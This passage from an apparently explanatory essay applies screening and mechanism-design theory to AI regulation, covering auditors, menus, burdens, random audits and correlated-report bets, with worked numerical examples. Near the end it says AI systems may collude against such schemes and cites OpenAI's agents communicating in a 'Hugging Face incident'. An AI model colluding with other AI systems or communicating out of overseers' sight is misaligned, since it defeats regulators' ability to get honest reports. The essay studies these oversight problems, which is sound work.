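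A mandate is therefore a good choice if developers' risks are fairly similar, or if a menu would sort developers badly. Nobody has measured how much the risks differ. A regulator could use the first few years of standard reports to find out before deciding whether a menu is worth introducing.

### Choosing the checkers

A mandate relies on accurate reports, so somebody has to check them. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence.

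ARI argues that government examiners should do all the work at first, because there is no healthy market for private verifiers yet. If one develops, the government would accredit verifiers separately for each area of risk. Initially, a verifier chosen by the developer would work alongside the government examiners. Later, two private verifiers would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

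The second verifier can help a lot. If the one the developer chose misses half of all serious problems and the assigned one misses a fifth, only a tenth will get past both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. ARI would investigate any marked difference between their findings, so a lenient verifier would risk being caught. But if both use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same problems. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and a second evaluator with the same tasks would have had the same difficulty.

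What the verifier checks matters just as much. The Illinois audit asks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass. ARI therefore separates whether a company complies with its framework from whether the framework is good enough, and would never let private verifiers decide the second question. Fryer's auditor would examine a company's systems directly, which comes closer to checking the risk itself.

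## Which simpler menus keep a guarantee?

A regulator that wanted a menu despite these gaps would be unlikely to find the best one, because that depends on how common each type of developer is. Simpler designs require less knowledge but give up some revenue or information.

### A separate menu for each trait

Suppose a regulator again sells permission to release a model publicly and permission to run it unsupervised. It knows that half of developers value each permission at 1 and half at 2. It doesn't know whether the developers that value one permission highly also value the other highly. Its average revenue per developer depends on this:

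| How the two values are related | Each permission sold for 1 | Both sold together for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 2 | 1.5 |
| Unrelated | 2 | 2.25 |
| Always opposite | 2 | 3 |

The regulator could earn more by selling the bundle, but earns 2 in every case by pricing the goods separately. No menu can guarantee more than 2, because if the two values are always equal, the pair is like a single good worth 2 or 4, and the regulator can earn at most 2 from such a good.

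Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, proves this in general. If the designer knows the distribution of each trait but not how the traits are correlated, no menu has a better worst case than the best one-trait menus offered side by side. On the square from 1 to 2, for example, two copies of Mussa and Rosen's menu earn 4/3 on average whatever the correlation. Rochet and Choné's menu earns more than 4/3 if the traits are independent, but less if they are always equal.

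To prove the result, Carroll has to find a correlation under which no other menu earns more than separate menus. Matching high values with high values, as in the first row of the table, doesn't always work. In an example from the paper's working version (Carroll 2016), one good is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the other is worth 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Separate prices earn 3. If the values rise together, the seller can earn 10/3 by charging 1 for the first good, 3 for the second and 5 for both.

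The proof extends the idea of virtual value. It assigns each allocation a penalty for the incentive it gives other types to choose it, then constructs a distribution in which the penalty for a pair of allocations is the sum of their separate penalties. The best pair for any type then consists of the allocations it would get from the separate menus.

Separate prices often remain best in the worst case even when the seller knows a little about the correlation between values. Carroll generated 1,000 random examples with two goods and assumed the seller knew that the values were not positively correlated. Separate prices still had the best worst case in 975 of them. But the seller can do better by adding a small discount for buying both goods if values vary continuously and are known to satisfy a stronger condition, negative correlation within every range.

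The guarantee also requires each trait to affect only its own part of the contract. In the payoff *cq − rq² − p(q)*, capability and risk both act on the same scope, so the regulator can't set one scope for the capability menu and another for the risk menu.

Adding a bond helps only in some cases. In the earlier example, where developers chose between a bond of 10 and a fee of 1, the chance of an incident didn't depend on scope, so the regulator could offer separate menus for scope and bonds. Suppose instead that the chance is 5% times *r* times scope. A developer with *r* = 1 would then expect to lose 0.5 on the bond at scope 1 and 1.5 at scope 3, so it would post the bond for a narrow release and pay the fee for a wide one. Carroll notes that when payoffs interact like this, the menu with the best worst case may have to link the traits.

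A regulator that knew exactly how incidents rise with scope could remove the interaction by reducing the bond to 3.33 at scope 3. But the developer would then have less at stake in each incident when incidents are most likely.

### Testing first, then making one offer

The regulator could also learn more before it offers anything. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening with Precise Seller Information*, study a seller that sees *n* independent signals of a buyer's values. As *n* grows, the best possible menu falls short of the buyer's full value by about

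*λ√(ln n / n)*,

where *λ* measures how much uncertainty a single signal leaves about the total value of all the goods. Selling everything as one bundle at one price falls short by the same amount, apart from a difference that becomes negligible. With separate prices, the seller has to replace *λ* with the sum of the uncertainties about each good. That sum is larger, because errors about different goods partly cancel when the seller only needs their total.

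For example, suppose each test result measures what each of the two permissions is worth to a developer, with independent standard errors of 3. After 100 results, the standard error is 0.3 for each permission and 0.42 for the pair. Frick and colleagues' pricing rule subtracts √(ln *n*) standard errors, about 2.15 of them here, from the estimated value. If the pair is estimated to be worth 20, the regulator asks for 19.09, a discount of 0.91. With separate prices, the discounts add up to 1.29, and the regulator would need about twice as many results to do as well.

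The developer refuses the single offer only about 1.6% of the time, so a cheaper option for developers that refuse would bring in little. A longer menu also can't much reduce the discount that everyone else receives. Frick and colleagues show that, once *n* is large enough, a seller with one bundle and 1% more signals earns more than a seller with the best menu. If a good costs more to supply than it is worth, the seller should leave it out of the bundle.

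This suggests that a regulator with a limited budget should fund tests before menu design. But the regulator would then rely on the tests for its knowledge, since nearly every developer accepts the offer and the choice reveals almost nothing.

The buyers in this model can't influence the signals, but a developer that knows its fee depends on test results has a reason to make its AI model look less valuable. If it can lower every result by 2, more tests only make the regulator more confident in the wrong number. Repeated tests that miss the same things don't count as independent signals either.

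### Paperwork and tests as burdens

Regulators can also screen by making some options tedious. Suppose a licence is worth 10 to a large developer and 6 to a small one, and the two types are equally common. A regulator that can use only fees earns the most by charging both types 6.

The regulator could add a long form that costs the large developer 5 to complete, perhaps because it exposes trade secrets, and the small one 1. It could then offer the licence for 10 without the form or for 5 with it. The large developer gains nothing by filling in the form, so it pays 10. The small one fills it in and breaks even. Average revenue rises to 7.5, even though the form is useless.

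If the large developer has a legal department and the small one doesn't, the form might instead be easier for the large one to complete. It then wouldn't help, because the large developer could easily fill it in to get the option meant for the small one.

Yang (2025), in *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, proves a general version. If the types that value the allocation more also tend to find the burden lighter, the best menu doesn't use the burden at all. This holds for any number of burdens and any way of combining them with fees. If those types tend to find the burden heavier, the designer should use it for some payoffs. Yang (2026), in *Screening Frontiers*, adds that when a government can also use taxes, even a burden that sorts people in the right direction can't help if it makes take-up respond less to a small tax cut.

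The theorem does not apply when the most capable models are too dangerous to release widely, because it assumes that if a wider release is good for society with one developer, it is also good with any developer that values the release more. An earlier version of the paper (Yang 2021) gives an insurance example that also applies to AI. Suppose a full licence is worth 2 to a less capable developer and 3 to a more capable one, but the more capable developer's model would do harm of 4 to other people. The two types of developer are equally common, and paperwork costs the less capable one 1 and the other nothing. If the regulator uses only fees, its revenue minus the harm is at best zero.

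The regulator can do better by offering a choice between a full licence for 2 and half a licence for 0.5 with half the paperwork. The more capable developer is willing to take the half licence, and the paperwork deters the other developer from taking it. Revenue minus harm rises to 0.25 per developer.

A capability test would work even better. The regulator could pay 1 to any developer that proves its model is capable and agrees not to release it. The less capable developer would like this payment but can't pass the test, so it buys the full licence. Revenue minus harm is then 0.5, and neither developer wastes time on forms.

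Tests are burdens too, and they may burden developers of risky models more. Whether this difference helps with screening depends on how much those developers want a wide release. Under full liability they would probably want it less than developers of safe models do. Yang's theorem then implies that making a test more burdensome doesn't improve the menu, so a regulator should judge a test only by the evidence it produces. If other people bear the harm and riskier models are also more profitable, the extra burden could help.

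### Short menus and searchable menus

The simplest restriction is to limit the number of options, but any fixed limit can cost a seller almost all of the maximum revenue. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods*, prove this for as few as two goods, if the buyer's values for them may be correlated in any way. Separate prices, bundling, and even the best menu without lotteries can lose just as much. Allowing lotteries doesn't help if the menu has to stay short. If the two values are independent, though, separate prices guarantee about 62% of the maximum.

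Carroll's result is compatible with this because the two results use different benchmarks. Hart and Nisan compare a menu with what the seller could have earned by knowing the correlation, while Carroll compares the worst cases of different menus. A regulator with separate menus might miss nearly all of the possible revenue, but no other menu would have guaranteed more.

Yang and Dworczak restrict menus differently, requiring them to be *searchable*. A menu is searchable if its options can be ordered so that a buyer who starts at any option and keeps moving to a better neighbouring one always ends at the best option. An order works if every buyer who would take the next step up the menu would also have taken the step before it. With one trait and single crossing, every menu without useless options meets this condition when its options are ordered by allocation.

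Comparing each option only with the next one down often fails when developers have several private traits. In the earlier example with a lottery, the regulator offered a 50% chance of the first permission for 0.50, the second permission for 2 and both for 5. A developer that values the first permission at 4 and the second at nothing would lose 1 by buying both and 2 by buying only the second, but would gain 1.50 on average from the lottery. If it starts from the most expensive option and compares that only with the next one down, it will choose both permissions and miss the lottery.

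This matters to the regulator because its inference from a developer's choice is wrong if the developer stopped searching too early.

Yang and Dworczak prove that the best searchable menu for *n* goods needs at most *n* priced tiers. Each tier gives at least as much of every good as the tier below, and the top tier includes everything. This holds for any distribution of values, whereas Lahr and Niemeyer showed that the unrestricted problem has almost no general rules. If the designer can use burdens as well as fees, the best searchable menu is a single licence with one fee and one fixed list of requirements. A designer that cares only about profit would leave the list empty. In the example with the form, the regulator would therefore have to go back to charging everyone 6.

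The restriction can reduce revenue. The lottery menu raised 7.5 from three developers that valued the permissions at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3). If a menu has to be searchable for every possible pair of values, the regulator can raise at most 6 from them, by selling both permissions together to the third. Yang and Dworczak also consider letting buyers search for each good separately, which works if the price of a bundle is the sum of its goods' separate prices. The regulator could then charge 3 for the first permission and 2 for the second, and raise 7.

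A searchable menu does not guarantee any fixed positive share of the maximum revenue. With two goods, such a menu needs only two priced options, so Hart and Nisan's result implies that it earns almost none of the maximum for some distributions.

### Random audits

With enough audits, a regulator can get honest reports without paying much rent. Suppose a developer with a risky model would gain 30 by claiming the model is safe, because safe models get a wider release. The regulator audits a random share *a* of the developers that make this claim. Audits expose 80% of the false claims they check, but wrongly reject 5% of the true ones. The penalty is 100.

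A false claim then costs 80*a* on average. Honest developers lose 5*a* to mistaken penalties, so the regulator has to cut their fee by 5*a* to keep them in the scheme, and a developer that lies gets the same cut. Lying doesn't pay if

*80a ≥ 30 + 5a*,

which requires an audit rate of at least 40%. If audits exposed only half of false claims, the rate would have to be 67%.

Fees can do some of the work instead. If the regulator makes the option for risky models cheaper by 12, the gain from lying falls to 18:

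| Penalty | Audit rate if lying gains 30 | Audit rate if lying gains 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 24% |
| 50 | 80% | 48% |
| 30 | impossible | 80% |

If an audit costs 2, the cheaper option saves the regulator 0.32 in audits for each safe developer but costs it 12 for each risky one. With a penalty of 100, the regulator should probably rely on audits. With a penalty of 30, it can't, because even auditing everyone would only deter gains of up to 22.5. If these figures are in millions of dollars, the $1 million that states can charge for a first violation is far below every penalty in the table.

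The regulator also has to keep auditing after the scheme starts to work. Once every developer reports honestly, audits produce only false alarms, and the regulator will be tempted to save money by stopping them. If it does, developers can again gain by lying.

### Bets on what others report

Other people may also know something about a developer's model. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that when buyers' private information is correlated, a seller can often take the entire surplus by making each buyer's payment depend on what the others report.

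Suppose two developers use similar methods, so that if one model is risky, the other probably is too. A developer with a risky model thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will report a risky model, while a developer with a safe model puts this at 30%. The regulator attaches a bet to the option for safe models. The developer wins 18 if the other also reports a safe model and loses 42 if it reports a risky one. A developer with a safe model breaks even on the bet, since 0.7 × 18 = 0.3 × 42. A developer with a risky model would expect to lose 30, which cancels the gain from lying, so the regulator gets honest reports without audits or rent.

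The stakes depend on how much the developers' beliefs differ. If a developer with a risky model put the chance at only 35%, the regulator would have to raise the stakes to 180 and 420. Many developers couldn't afford to lose that much, and cautious ones would refuse the bet.

Bergemann and colleagues apply the same idea to AI systems. The designer asks each system about the others, rewards accurate answers with a proper scoring rule, and adjusts the rewards to cancel each system's private preferences. If systems of different types have different beliefs about the others, the designer can achieve any outcome this way. This works even when the stakes are high, because the designer can raise a system's reward as far as it likes without giving anything up. Bergemann and colleagues treat this as a benchmark, and suggest that designers may want schemes that depend less on exactly what systems believe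 about each other.

Collusion is the main danger. If two developers with risky models both claim their models are safe, each gains 30 from the lie and wins 18 from the bet. They may not have to talk to each other, since a developer that expects the other to lie does best by lying too. AI systems might collude more easily than companies, especially if they are copies of the same model or find a way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

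A regulator can use its own test results instead of relying on a second developer, as long as the developer being screened hasn't seen them. If a test flags 80% of risky models and 30% of safe ones, the bet above works with the same stakes. Under Singh and colleagues' licences, providers also bet on results they don't yet know. Frick and colleagues exclude such bets from their model because their buyers already know the data the seller has collected. If the results leaked, the bet would fail in the same way, since a developer that knew the test hadn't flagged its risky model could claim the model was safe without risk.
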